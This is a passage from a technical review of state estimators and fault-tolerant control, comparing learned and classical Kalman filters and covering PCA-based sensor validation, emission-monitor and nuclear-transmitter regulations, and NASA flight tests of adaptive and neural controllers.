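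Another test used recorded data from a Segway robot to estimate its position from speed readings alone. KalmanNet's mean squared error was about half that of a Kalman filter with tuned noise values, which did no better than adding up the speeds. The plain recurrent network did far worse than both. Adding a state for the speed bias would not have helped the Kalman filter, because a constant bias cannot be estimated from speed readings alone. KalmanNet probably learned the odometer's typical errors, since the training and test data came from the same trip. If the odometer later developed a different bias, the learned correction could be wrong. The test was also small, using a single 277-second sequence.

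### How much comes from tuning

Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, found that careful tuning can reverse the result of a comparison. Their neural filter for tracking aircraft-like targets by radar clearly beat a standard Kalman filter. They then tuned the Kalman filter's noise values by gradient descent on the same training data, as they had trained the network. The tuned Kalman filter beat the network, including on targets that accelerated more or less sharply than those in training.

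*Q* and *R* need tuning even when the true noise is known, because they also have to account for errors in the model. In a simplified version of the radar problem, the filter processed each speed reading using an uncertain direction to the target, which added error beyond the sensor's own noise. Gradient descent raised the noise value for speed about 13-fold relative to that for position, and the mean squared error fell by 44 per cent. On real videos of pedestrians, the same method cut the error by 18 per cent.

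Greenberg and colleagues list ten studies that tuned a Kalman filter less carefully than the network they compared it with. Including KalmanNet seems a little harsh, because that study tuned its filter by grid search. But grid search is practical only for a few parameters, and the radar filter's two noise matrices contain 31.

The tuned Kalman filter does not always outperform neural filters. In *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021), an earlier version of this work, it outperformed all three neural filters on one benchmark but did worse than one of them on another. The radar experiments also had no sensor faults, so they show the value of tuning only in normal operation.

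### Outliers and real flights

In *Unscented KalmanNet*, Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026) included outliers in their tests. Their baseline was an unscented Kalman filter (UKF), which passes a few sample points through the nonlinear model instead of linearising it. Their design starts as an ordinary UKF, and two networks learn limited corrections to its noise values and gain. It keeps the UKF's variance calculation, and its training penalises a variance that does not match the actual errors.

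In the first test, a simulated radar tracked a turning target, and 10 per cent of its readings had an extra range error, typically 70 to 160 m, and an error in direction. The second test used recordings from 11 real drone flights, with each flight in turn held back from training. The table gives root-mean-square position errors. The last column shows how often the drone's true state lay inside the region that should contain it 95 per cent of the time.

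| Method | Radar, normal readings | Radar, outliers | Drone | Inside the 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw radar position | 52 m | 355 m | – | – |
| UKF | 90 m | 115 m | 0.55 m | 2.8% |
| KalmanNet | 53 m | 355 m | 0.51 m | No region given |
| Bayesian KalmanNet | 53 m | 355 m | 0.48 m | 53.9% |
| Unscented KalmanNet | 74 m | 93 m | 0.43 m | 91.2% |

KalmanNet's estimates nearly matched the raw radar readings, even though its training data contained the same kind of outliers. Its error over all readings was 123 m, compared with 92 m for the UKF. A network that can output any gain should be able to match or beat the UKF, so its training probably went wrong. Ko and Shafieezadeh trained the rival networks themselves, and KalmanNet's developers might have achieved a lower error with it.

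The UKF was also weaker than it needed to be. It assumed smaller disturbances than the real ones, so it relied too heavily on its model, and it had no rule for rejecting outliers. This is probably why it did worse than the raw radar on normal readings. A tuned UKF with such a rule might have improved both radar figures, so the test does not show that Unscented KalmanNet beats the best classical filter.

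The drone flights also tested sparse readings, because a speed measurement arrived at only one step in 50. This measurement came from adding up readings from the same accelerometer used for the prediction. A bias in the accelerometer therefore corrupted both, and the filter could not detect the bias by comparing them. The learned filters could learn typical errors from the other ten flights, while the UKF used fixed noise values and had no bias state. The test included the accelerometer's ordinary errors but no injected faults.

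### Outside the training data

A learned Kalman gain can fail badly on a new system. *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation* (2026) trained several filters on one chaotic system and tested them on another. KalmanNet, which learns its gain, had an average error of 29.8. A classical filter that re-estimates its noise values as it runs had an error of 2.26. A hybrid version of that filter, which uses a network to control how fast it discounts old data, reduced the error to 0.49. Another classical adaptive filter had an error of 1.17 but diverged in 5.4 per cent of runs, nearly twice as often as any other method.

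*Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) tries to solve this by detecting when the system has changed and then adapting KalmanNet. Its results depend strongly on the setting. In one set of tests, the EKF beat both the adaptive and the ordinary KalmanNet at all four noise levels. In another, the adaptive version beat the EKF by 8 to 11 dB at all four. The ordinary KalmanNet did worse than the EKF in all eight cases, though by less than 1 dB in two.

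A change in the noise alone seems easier to handle. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) stayed close to the optimal Kalman filter when the measurement noise differed from the training noise, although its estimated variances did not always match its errors.

### Choosing an estimator for a plant

A learned estimator is most justified when the model is known to be poor, its errors are consistent, and there are records of the true state. Such records are hard to obtain in a plant. Revach and colleagues suggest installing extra sensors during development, but few plants could be fitted with sensors for every state. A simulator supplies the true states, but if it uses the same wrong model as the filter, the network cannot learn to correct that model.

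Classical estimators are easier to extend. When a thermometer starts to drift, an engineer needs no new training data to add its bias as a state (if the other readings make it observable), increase its noise variance *R*, or leave it out of the calculation. KalmanNet takes the latest reading as an input, so it would need a substitute for a missing one. Revach and colleagues did not test it with missing readings or outliers. *Robust Filtering* (2025) treats a missing reading as a special case of an outlier, and its classical filters gave similar results for both in simulation.

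Classical filters also report a variance, which an operator or a policy can use to judge how far to trust the estimate. But the UKF's 2.8 per cent on the drone shows that the variance can be almost worthless if *Q* and *R* are wrong. An engineer can check the variance without knowing the true state by comparing the residuals with their expected size. This check misses a constant bias that the estimate has absorbed, because the predictions then agree with the false readings.

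For a plant with a usable model, a well-tuned Kalman filter with an outlier rule is therefore the sensible starting point, with moving-horizon estimation where physical limits matter. A hybrid such as Unscented KalmanNet is worth trying if that filter still makes consistent errors.

### Giving estimates to a policy trained on true states

A policy trained only on true states can perform worse when it receives estimates, even from a good estimator. Suppose the policy is linear, *u* = −*kx*, and the estimate is *x* + *e*. The policy then applies −*kx* − *ke*, so the estimation error acts as an extra disturbance at the valve. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise and quadratic penalties, the separation principle guarantees that the best controller for true states is still the best one when it receives Kalman estimates. This guarantee does not cover a neural network on a nonlinear plant.

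The errors are also more harmful than random noise. If an unmeasured inflow raises the level in the example tank by 1 cm a minute, the estimate from a Kalman filter with a gain of 0.3 settles 2.3 cm below the true level. The tank can tolerate that, but a similar lag could make a fast robot unstable. The policy can also increase the estimator's errors. On a simulated Cassie robot, small errors led to unusual movements that the estimator handled badly.

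The policy also receives no measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose the level must stay below 2.20 m and the estimate is 2.10 m. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the tank is almost certainly safe. After a long outage the standard deviation might be 10 cm, giving a 16 per cent chance that the level is already too high. A policy trained on true levels would set the same valve opening in both cases.

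Wang and colleagues avoid this by training the policy on estimates from the start and giving it both the mean and the variance of each estimate. On most of their simulated robots, with up to 30 per cent of readings missing, this policy did better than recurrent policies trained for ten times as many steps. Part of the gain may have come from learning a model of the robot alongside the policy, because on HalfCheetah the method scored 4,156 against 1,549 for ordinary PPO even with complete, clean readings. They left to future work the problem of sensors that suddenly give wildly wrong values. Preparing a policy for such faults would require running the estimator during training and feeding it false readings too, so that the policy learns to act on the resulting estimates.

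## Plant data: checking and rebuilding readings from correlated instruments

A Kalman filter needs equations for how the plant changes over time. Many plants have no good equations but have years of records from instruments whose readings rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) extracts these relations from the records. Software can then use them to check each reading against the others and replace one that does not fit.

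### From healthy records to a rebuilt value

Dunia, Qin and colleagues (1996), in *Identification of faulty sensors using principal component analysis*, find a bad sensor by rebuilding each reading in turn, and they tried this on data from a boiler. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take readings from a healthy period, subtract each sensor's mean and usually divide by its standard deviation.
2. Find the few directions in which the readings vary most. These are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues, and they form the columns of a matrix *P*.
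3. Split each new set of readings *x* into a modelled part *PP*ᵀ*x* and a residual *x̃* = (*I* − *PP*ᵀ)*x*.
4. Add up the squares of the residual. If the sum exceeds a limit derived from the healthy data, raise an alarm.
5. For each sensor *i*, calculate the correction that reduces this sum the most.
6. Blame the sensor whose correction leaves the smallest sum, and use its corrected value.

Bose, Kumar and Venkateswarlu (2005), in *Detection, isolation and reconstruction of faulty sensors using principal component analysis*, derive the correction by minimising the squared residual. For a single sensor it comes to

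estimated error *f*ᵢ = *x̃*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ,

rebuilt value = *x*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ,

squared residual afterwards = Σ*x̃*ⱼ² − *x̃*ᵢ²/*c*ᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is the *i*th number on the diagonal of *I* − *PP*ᵀ.

Suppose three thermometers measure the same liquid, and their readings deviate from normal by 0, 0 and 3 °C. One component describes all three with equal weights, so the modelled part of each deviation is the average of the three, 1 °C. The residuals are −1, −1 and 2, and their squares add up to 6. Each *c*ᵢ is 2/3.

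| Thermometer to correct | Original reading | Rebuilt reading | Squared residual afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the third thermometer removes the whole residual, so it is the suspect. Dunia and colleagues also reach the rebuilt value by repeated substitution. The software replaces the reading of 3 with the modelled value of 1, which lowers the average to 1/3. It then substitutes 1/3 and repeats the process until the value settles at 0.

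With only two thermometers, reading 0 and 3, the squared residual is 4.5, and correcting either one reduces it to zero. The software can therefore detect a fault but cannot tell which thermometer has it. Bose and colleagues state that, in general, identifying the faulty sensor requires at least two more sensors than components. Even this may not be sufficient, because some faults produce the same pattern of residuals. In *A unified geometric approach to process and sensor fault identification and reconstruction*, Dunia and Qin describe each fault by its direction among the readings. Two faults are indistinguishable if their directions leave parallel residuals, as with the two flowmeters on the example tank.

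The method also assumes that most instruments are accurate. If two of the three thermometers read 3 °C too high, the best single correction changes the healthy one's value from 0 to 3 °C.

With too few components, normal variation ends up in the residual and causes false alarms, but a model with as many components as sensors reproduces every reading exactly, including faulty ones. The patent *Sensor validation apparatus and method* (2000) chooses the number of components that gives the best rebuilt values, while Bose and colleagues use a rule based on the average eigenvalue.

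### Why the largest residual can belong to a healthy sensor

A simpler way to find the faulty sensor is to look for the one that contributes most to the squared residual. In the thermometer example, the contributions are 1, 1 and 4, so this method identifies the right instrument. The two healthy thermometers still account for a third of the total because the bad reading pulls the average away from their readings.

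The simple rule fails when one sensor dominates the model. Suppose the first sensor normally moves by 3 units whenever the other two move by 1, and nobody has rescaled the readings. The first sensor then develops an error of 11 units. The modelled part is (9, 3, 3), which leaves residuals of 2, −3 and −3, so the contributions (the squared residuals) are 4, 9 and 9. Both healthy sensors have larger contributions than the faulty one. Reconstruction still identifies the faulty sensor, because correcting it leaves no residual, while correcting either of the others leaves 12.1 of the total squared residual of 22.

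Qin and Li use a different remedy in *Detection, Identification, and Reconstruction of Faulty Sensors with Maximized Sensitivity* (1999). They construct several residuals, each insensitive to one group of faults and as sensitive as possible to the others. The pattern of alarms then identifies the faulty sensor, as in a bank of observers.

### Faulty sensor or changed plant

Dunia and colleagues calculate a *sensor validity index* for each instrument, which compares the squared residual after correcting its reading with the squared residual before. As a plain ratio, this would be 0 for the bad thermometer and 0.75 for the two good ones. When there is no fault, however, the ratio means little because both residuals are just small amounts of noise. If three healthy thermometers have equal, independent Gaussian noise, at least one of them will have a ratio below 0.1 in 61 per cent of readings.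 Dunia and colleagues therefore filter the index over time, and they call the choice of filter an important tuning parameter. A slower filter wrongly flags healthy instruments less often but takes longer to identify a real fault.

A change in the plant can also break the learned relations. If the thermometers read −3, 0 and 3, the squared residual is 18, and correcting any one reading leaves at least 4.5. Either several sensors have failed or the liquid no longer has a uniform temperature. A cautious program would rebuild a reading only if correcting that reading alone removes nearly all of the residual.

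That precaution does not cover a plant fault that changes only one instrument's reading. A real hot spot next to the third thermometer would also produce readings of 0, 0 and 3. The software would replace the 3, the only sign of the hot spot, with a 0, and a controller that used the rebuilt value would not respond.

Bose and colleagues fed rebuilt values to controllers in a simulated cooled reactor with four sensors and three PI controllers. They fitted the model to the first 5 minutes of a 25-minute run, then raised the random noise in one or two temperature sensors from 5 per cent of the reading to as much as 20 per cent. After reconstruction, the readings passed the detection tests again, but this is weak evidence that the rebuilt temperatures were right. The method picks the value that minimises one of the test statistics, so even a wrong value is almost guaranteed to pass. They report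 no figures for how well the controllers held their setpoints. When both temperature sensors were noisy, they also applied the same correction to both, although independent noise would require a different correction for each.

### Autoassociative networks

PCA fits straight-line relations, but many relations in a plant are curved. With the valve on the example tank fixed at 40 per cent, the square-root law gives outflows of 14.1, 20.0 and 28.3 m³ per hour at levels of 1, 2 and 4 m. A straight line through the first and last points gives 18.9 at 2 m. A linear model would therefore leave a residual of 1.1 m³ per hour even with perfect instruments, and the alarm limit would have to allow for it.

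Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, replaced the linear relations of principal component analysis (PCA) with a neural network that learns to reproduce its own inputs. The readings pass through a mapping layer, a narrow bottleneck and a second mapping layer to the output. The bottleneck has fewer units than there are sensors, so the network cannot copy each reading separately and has to use the relations between them. Training minimises the sum of squared differences between inputs and outputs, as PCA does.

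Kramer explains that the network needs three hidden layers because it has to learn two functions, one that compresses the readings and one that restores them. One hidden layer of nonlinear units is enough to approximate any continuous function, so each of the two needs its own hidden layer, with the bottleneck between them. Without the two mapping layers, a network with a linear bottleneck performs ordinary PCA.

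The network also needs more data. With *m* sensors, *f* bottleneck units and *M* units in each mapping layer, it has

2*M*(*m* + *f* + 1) + *m* + *f*

adjustable numbers. For 20 sensors, 3 bottleneck units and 10 units in each mapping layer, that makes 503. Kramer recommends keeping this figure to a fraction of the number of recorded values, and suspects overfitting if the error on held-back data is twice the training error or more. A thousand sets of readings would give 20,000 values, which sounds like plenty. But a slow plant changes little from one minute to the next, so a thousand successive minutes may contain only a few different operating conditions.

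Kramer tested the network on simulated batch reactions, to compress data rather than find faults. Engineers soon tried the idea on sensors. Upadhyaya and Eryurek (1992), in *Application of Neural Networks for Sensor Validation and Plant Monitoring*, used autoassociative networks to estimate power-plant variables from one another. But a bad input can distort every output, just as the third thermometer distorted the average. Najafi (2003), in *Use of Autoassociative Neural Networks for Sensor Diagnostics*, added a second optimisation so the network could identify the faulty sensor.

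Today such a network is called an autoencoder, and it often has more layers or takes a window of past readings. A common variant is trained on corrupted readings with the correct ones as the target, so it learns to correct a bad value using the other sensors' readings. This resembles sensor dropout and has the same weakness, because the network is trained only on the faults somebody generated. An autoencoder also needs the same spare information as PCA.

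### Emission monitors that check their own inputs

Rebuilt readings are useful in predictive emission monitors. These estimate a pollutant in a chimney, such as nitrogen oxides from a gas-fired boiler, from ordinary process readings instead of measuring the gas continuously. *Self-Validating Inferential Sensors with Application to Air Emission Monitoring* (Qin, Yue and Dunia, 1997) points out that the more inputs such an estimate uses, the more likely it is that one has failed. If each of 30 sensors works 99 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, all 30 work together only 74 per cent of the time.

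Their design first checks the inputs with a PCA model, which finds a failed sensor and rebuilds its reading. In the conference version, *A Self-validating Inferential Sensor for Emission Monitoring*, the validated components then go to a linear regression or a neural network, which predicts the emissions. A learned controller could use the same arrangement, with the policy in place of the emission model.

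US rules make checks on the inputs compulsory. EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, covers predictive monitors installed after 24 April 2009 that plants use to show compliance with certain federal emission limits. Its main conditions are:

- The monitor normally uses at least three inputs, and the plant has to define a permitted range for each. Emission data from outside these ranges do not count as quality-assured, even if the sensor is working properly.
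- A program or a person must check every input at least once a day, for instance by comparing redundant sensors or using a validation model.
- The plant needs approval before it uses rebuilt values in place of a failed sensor's readings.
- If a new sensor in a critical position gives a different output or scaling, the plant must repeat the accuracy test.
- Changes that could significantly affect emissions, such as an ageing turbine or a new operating mode, require a new certification. The deadline is 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever comes first.

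The accuracy test compares the monitor with a reference measurement of the gas. A monitor for continual compliance needs at least 27 test runs, nine at each of three operating levels. The relative accuracy at each level is

(average difference + confidence term) / average reference value,

and it may not exceed 10 per cent for concentrations above 100 ppm. Suppose that in nine runs the reference averages 150 ppm, and the monitor differs from it by 6 ppm on average, with a standard deviation of 9 ppm. The confidence term is 2.306 × 9/√9 = 6.9 ppm, so the relative accuracy is 8.6 per cent and the monitor passes. It also passes the bias test, which requires a correction only if the average difference exceeds the confidence term. A bias of 4 per cent can therefore remain.

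After certification, the plant normally compares the monitor with a portable analyser or a reference method every quarter and repeats a fuller test every year. These comparisons can reveal a shared or slowly growing error that the input checks missed. But the mandatory tests measure the accuracy of the emission estimate, not the share of sensor faults the daily check catches, and testing the fault alarm is optional.

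A daily check is reasonable for an emission report, because the plant can discard a bad day's data afterwards. It would be far too slow for a controller. The example tank filled within an hour when a stuck reading shut its valve.

### Online monitoring of nuclear transmitters

Nuclear plants have the best-documented checks of this kind. The checks rely on duplicate instruments, since several transmitters often measure the same pressure, level or flow. Technicians have traditionally recalibrated the transmitters during refuelling outages. Online monitoring uses recorded readings to identify which ones need attention.

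The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first accepted the approach in 2000, with fourteen stipulations. Shumaker's *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* reports that the industry found a few of them too restrictive and expensive and did not use the approach to reduce calibrations. Shumaker's company, Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), submitted a new version in 2020.

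The method averages the readings of a group of transmitters and calculates each one's deviation from the average. If a deviation exceeds a set limit, technicians check that transmitter at the next outage. The method is close to PCA with one component and equal weights, and like PCA it spreads one transmitter's error across the deviations of the others. When one of four transmitters drifts by 4 units, the average moves by 1, so the faulty transmitter deviates by 3 and each healthy one by −1.

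*Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) compares the method with manual calibration at Sizewell B, a British plant that used both at the same time.

| Result | Share of calibrations |
|---|---|
| Both methods agreed | 81.8% |
| Online monitoring flagged a transmitter that manual calibration found acceptable | 17.7% |
| Manual calibration found a fault that online monitoring had missed | about 0.5% |

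The draft also cites data in which roughly 10 per cent of transmitters needed adjustment. If the same share applied at Sizewell B, online monitoring found about 95 per cent of the transmitters that needed work, and about a third of its flags were correct. Technicians could still have skipped 73 per cent of the calibrations. An unnecessary flag does little harm, since it only adds one calibration during a planned outage.

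Averaging cannot detect a drift that all the transmitters share. If all four read 3 units too high, every deviation from the average is zero. The NRC asked AMS for evidence about shared drift, and neither the calibration records AMS supplied nor the experience at Sizewell B showed any. The method still sets a maximum interval, called a *backstop*, after which technicians must calibrate at least one transmitter in each group by hand.

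Drift monitoring has two other limits. In normal operation, a pressure may never come near the value at which the safety system has to act, so the records may contain no evidence of the transmitter's accuracy there. If engineers cannot justify applying the monitoring results to the unused part of the range, the transmitter stays on its fixed calibration schedule. Drift monitoring can identify only 31 of the 35 failure modes in the studies that AMS cites. The other four involve fluid changes or blocked holes inside the transmitter. To detect problems that slow a transmitter's response, AMS also analyzes the rapid fluctuations in its signal.

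The NRC accepted the method to the extent set out in its safety evaluation of 11 August 2021, according to *-A Verification of AMS Topical Report AMS-TR-0720R2* (Holonich, 2021). Each operator still has to apply for a licence amendment. AMS reports that two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to use the approved method. The company's undated tally lists approvals for six reactors and applications for eleven more. In October 2025, Florida Power & Light asked to adopt the method at seven reactors on four sites (*Fleet License Amendment Request 25-01*, 2025).

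AMS also states that the method can extend calibration intervals to as many as 12 fuel cycles, or 18 years at 18 months a cycle. In a group of four, for example, calibrating one transmitter every three cycles in rotation would mean each is calibrated once every 12 cycles. The long interval makes the backstop important, because a transmitter's last calibration may by then be weak evidence of its present accuracy.

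None of this changes what the reactor's control and protection systems receive. Florida Power & Light says the change affects only when technicians calibrate the sensors, and that the plants will operate as before. The nuclear experience is therefore good evidence that comparing duplicate sensors can find drift in working plants, but it provides no evidence about controllers that run on rebuilt readings.

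### Rebuilt readings as input to a learned controller

A policy that uses rebuilt readings can move the plant away from its target if the model that rebuilds them is outdated. Suppose the level sensor on the example tank has failed, and software rebuilds the level from the outflow and the valve position. Deposits then narrow the valve, so it passes 5 per cent less at any given opening and level. To pass the same flow at the same opening, the true level must be 1/0.95² = 1.11 times as high as the model calculates. A controller that holds the rebuilt level at 2.00 m therefore holds the true level at 2.22 m, which is above the 2.20 m limit in the earlier example.

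Refitting the model every month would keep up with the deposits, but it would also build slow sensor drift into the model as normal behaviour. The EPA and the NRC deal with this by requiring measurements that don't depend on the model, such as a reference gas measurement or a manual calibration. A plant that runs a controller on rebuilt readings would need similar checks, often enough that the process can tolerate the error that builds up between them.

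The controller creates another problem, because plant records contain its own habits as well as the physics. Take a proportional controller on the tank that opens the valve by 50 percentage points per metre. Apart from noise, every record fits

valve opening = 40 + 50 × (level − 2.00).

PCA fits this relation as readily as it would fit a mass balance. When the level sensor fails and its reading is reported missing, a model that relies on this relation rebuilds the level as 2.00 + (opening − 40)/50. The controller calculates a new valve opening from this value and gets the opening the valve already has. The valve then stays where it is while the true level rises or falls. The residual remains zero, so it doesn't reveal that the rebuilt level is stuck.

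Installing a learned policy can cause the opposite error, a false alarm, because the policy moves the valve by a different rule and healthy readings no longer match the old records. Engineers can leave valve positions out of the model, but then they lose information about the outflow. A better option is to record data while the valve makes small test movements that do not depend on the level. This lets engineers separate the valve's effect on the plant from the controller's response to the plant.

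Even a model fitted to suitable data needs testing with the controller running, as the failed sensor estimates on the simulated Cassie robot showed.

The policy should also receive the expected error of a rebuilt value, as with any estimate, because that error can vary widely. With three thermometers, the rebuilt reading is the average of the two healthy ones, so it has less noise than a single thermometer. In the example with unequal sensors, the rebuilt first reading is 1.5 times the sum of the other two, so it has 2.1 times the noise of a single sensor.

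## Flight tests of adaptive and neural controllers

Controllers that detect or adapt to faults have been tested on aircraft for longer than on any other real machine. Most flight programmes simulated damage to the aircraft or its control surfaces. NASA's F-8 programme is the most relevant to plants because it tested sensor faults.

### Two sensors and a calculated third on the F-8

A flight computer can identify a faulty sensor among three by majority vote, but when two sensors disagree, it needs other information to tell which is wrong. *F-8 DFBW sensor failure identification using analytic redundancy* (Deckert, Desai and colleagues, 1977) describes a system that could identify the faulty sensor of a pair on NASA's F-8 Digital Fly-by-Wire, a jet with computer-operated control surfaces. The full report, *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification* (1978), argues that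 a third sensor adds cost but is useful for little besides voting. The software replaces the third sensor's reading with a calculation from other instruments. For example, it can check a pitch-rate gyro against the change in the aircraft's pitch angle.

Deckert (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis*, describes the version that flew:

1. The software averages the difference between two like sensors over a short window. If the average exceeds three quarters of a preset bias *μ*, one of the sensors has probably failed.
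2. For each of the two, it calculates the residual *r* between the reading and the value that other instruments imply.
3. At every time step, it adds (*μ*/*σ*²)(*μ*/2 + *E* − *r*) to a running total for that sensor. Here *σ*² is the noise variance, and *E* is the largest residual that model errors and normal sensor errors could cause. (The formula is for a positive bias.)
4. If the total falls below zero, the software marks the sensor as conditionally failed. If it falls below a second, lower threshold, the software rejects the sensor.

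On the example tank, with *μ* at 200 mm and *E* at 50 mm, only residuals above 150 mm would count as evidence of a fault in a level sensor. Deckert considered the allowance *E* more important than the choice of statistical test, because a slowly changing residual can come from a model error as easily as from a fault.

The software flew 13 times between September 1979 and July 1981, for about nine hours in total. It ran alongside the aircraft's existing fault detection and did not affect the controls. Pilots used a panel to add artificial faults to the sensor readings. The table shows how many seconds the software took to identify the faulty sensor in nearly steady flight.

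| Sensor | Constant bias of 1.5*μ* | Drift of *μ* per second | Reading jumps to its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | 0.54 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| Pitch rate | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.24 |
| Lateral acceleration | 0.3 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Vertical acceleration | 6.51 | 3.84 | 0.36 |

The vertical accelerometers took longer partly because *E* had to allow for sudden changes in the wind.

Two real failures also occurred. When an angle-of-attack sensor broke, the software identified it 24 seconds before the existing system detected a fault. On another flight, a computer failure sent every reading from the first set of sensors to its negative limit, and the software rejected the whole set within 1.3 seconds.

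The software's main difficulty was identifying a biased vertical accelerometer in tight turns. Deckert traced this to an error of −0.05 in both Mach meters, which used the same pressure openings. Because the meters shared this error, comparing them did not reveal it, but it made the check on the accelerometers unreliable. When Deckert removed the error from the recorded data and reran the software, the difficulty disappeared.

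The programme also required a lot of manual work. The team had to replace the attitude gyros, which were too inaccurate in steep banks, and allow for altimeters that lagged and stuck by 10 to 30 m. Deckert called the data analysis painstaking and tedious, and thought it impractical to repeat that much work for every aircraft in a fleet. Nine hours were too few to measure the rates of false and missed alarms.

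### The X-15 accident

Controllers that adjusted themselves in flight were in use in the 1960s. The third X-15, a rocket plane, carried one called the MH-96. It raised its gains until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then lowered the gains. This kept the aircraft's response similar in thin and dense air without a table of settings for each condition.

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 with the MH-96 adaptive controller went out of control at 230,000 feet (70 km) and nearly five times the speed of sound, killing its pilot, Michael Adams, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA analysis. The controller was only one part of the chain of events. An electrical disturbance had already degraded the controls, and Adams probably misread a display before the aircraft began to spin. The aircraft came out of the spin, but the MH-96 then failed to lower its gain enough as the air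 became denser, and the aircraft pitched violently and broke up.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96. They also proposed an adaptive controller that, unlike the MH-96, had a proof of stability. Such a proof would have removed one of the MH-96's weaknesses, but it holds only while the aircraft, sensors and actuators meet its assumptions. The same researchers returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010).

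### Model inversion with a neural correction

NASA's later F-15 programme combined a simple model of the aircraft with a neural network that corrected the model's errors. Let *x* be a rate of rotation, such as the pitch rate, and *u* the deflection of a control surface:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *bu* + Δ.

The numbers *a* and *b* belong to the controller's model, and Δ is everything the model gets wrong, including the effects of damage. To produce an acceleration *v*, the controller solves the model for *u*, which is the "inversion":

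*u* = (*v* − *ax*)/*b*, so that d*x*/d*t* = *v* + Δ.

A reference model calculates the rate *x*_r that a well-behaved aircraft would have after the pilot's command. The controller then sets

*v* = d*x*_r/d*t* + *U* − *N*.

*U* is a PID correction for the difference between *x*_r and the measured rate, and *N* is the network's estimate of Δ. If *N* equals Δ, the errors cancel and the aircraft follows the reference model.

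The F-15's network was simple. *N* was a weighted sum of inputs *B*ᵢ, such as the pilot's command and the tracking errors, and each weight *W*ᵢ changed according to

d*W*ᵢ/d*t* = −*G*ᵢ(*UB*ᵢ + *L*ᵢ|*U*|*W*ᵢ).

*G*ᵢ sets the speed of learning. The first term changes the weight as long as there is an error, and the second pulls the weight towards zero. The controller adapts to the error whatever its cause, so it needs no diagnosis.

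Engineers limit the adaptation because even a healthy aircraft cannot follow an abrupt command exactly, and a network that kept learning from such errors would keep raising the gain until the aircraft oscillated. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the F-15 team limited the size of the weights and set dead zones that made the network ignore errors up to 120 per cent of those in fairly aggressive simulated flight without a failure.

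A further safeguard dealt with failures of the network, which ran on a single computer, while the main flight controls had four channels. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe a limiter that allowed small, fast corrections and large, slow ones. If the network's output moved too far too quickly, the limiter held it back and eventually switched the experimental controller off. Another setting froze the network's adjustments.

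### From the X-36 to the F-15

A neural controller for damaged aircraft flew on the X-36, a remotely piloted, tailless jet built at 28 per cent scale. The software, called RESTORE, was meant to compensate for damaged or faulty flaps, ailerons and rudders. NASA reports that two flights in December 1998 proved it viable, but that is too few to show how reliable it was.

The first neural-network flights on the F-15 used a network trained before take-off. It gave the controller estimates of how the aircraft would respond, and Tech Briefs lists learning in flight as a later phase. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights in four weeks. The software worked well overall, but it overshot somewhat in pitch, and some pilots found it "a bit sloppy".

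In 2006, the network learned in flight on a modified F-15 with canards, small wings ahead of the main ones. In one test, the software froze the left half of the horizontal tail at its normal position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pitch command then produced only half the intended pitching force and made the aircraft roll.

Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold their position. They used the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best, 10 is worst, and ratings below 4 count as good. Both pilots gave a 2 when there was no failure.

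| Frozen position | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

In the −2° test, pilot A said the aircraft felt less sluggish with the network on, and the unwanted roll after a pitch command was about 30 per cent smaller. But in two of the three tests, pilot B had a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's own corrections kept the aircraft rocking.

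Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to one of the network's weights, which fed the roll rate into the pitch control. A larger value of another weight would have cancelled the effect, but that weight hardly changed, because even while the aircraft rocked, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone that kept the network from learning too much.

The pilots adapted too, which made the network's contribution harder to measure. Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between two flights without help from the network. In a separate test, the pilots tracked another aircraft through a tight turn. With the tail frozen at its normal position, both found pitch oscillations more likely when the network was on.

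The network helped more clearly in the second simulated failure, in which the software changed how the canards responded to the angle of attack and made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how much the pitch control could weaken before the aircraft became unstable. For the largest change tested both with and without the network, the network raised this margin from 18 to 44 per cent.

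But the weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, the network raised the gain again and one weight reached its limit. The higher gain brought the response closer to the reference model but reduced the margin against fast oscillations, which the network did not measure. Raising it further could eventually have made the airframe vibrate.

Bomben and colleagues concluded that the design had needed a lot of tuning, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". An early version with a stronger conventional controller handled the simulated failures well with little help from the network, but it risked making the airframe vibrate.

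### Simpler laws on the F/A-18

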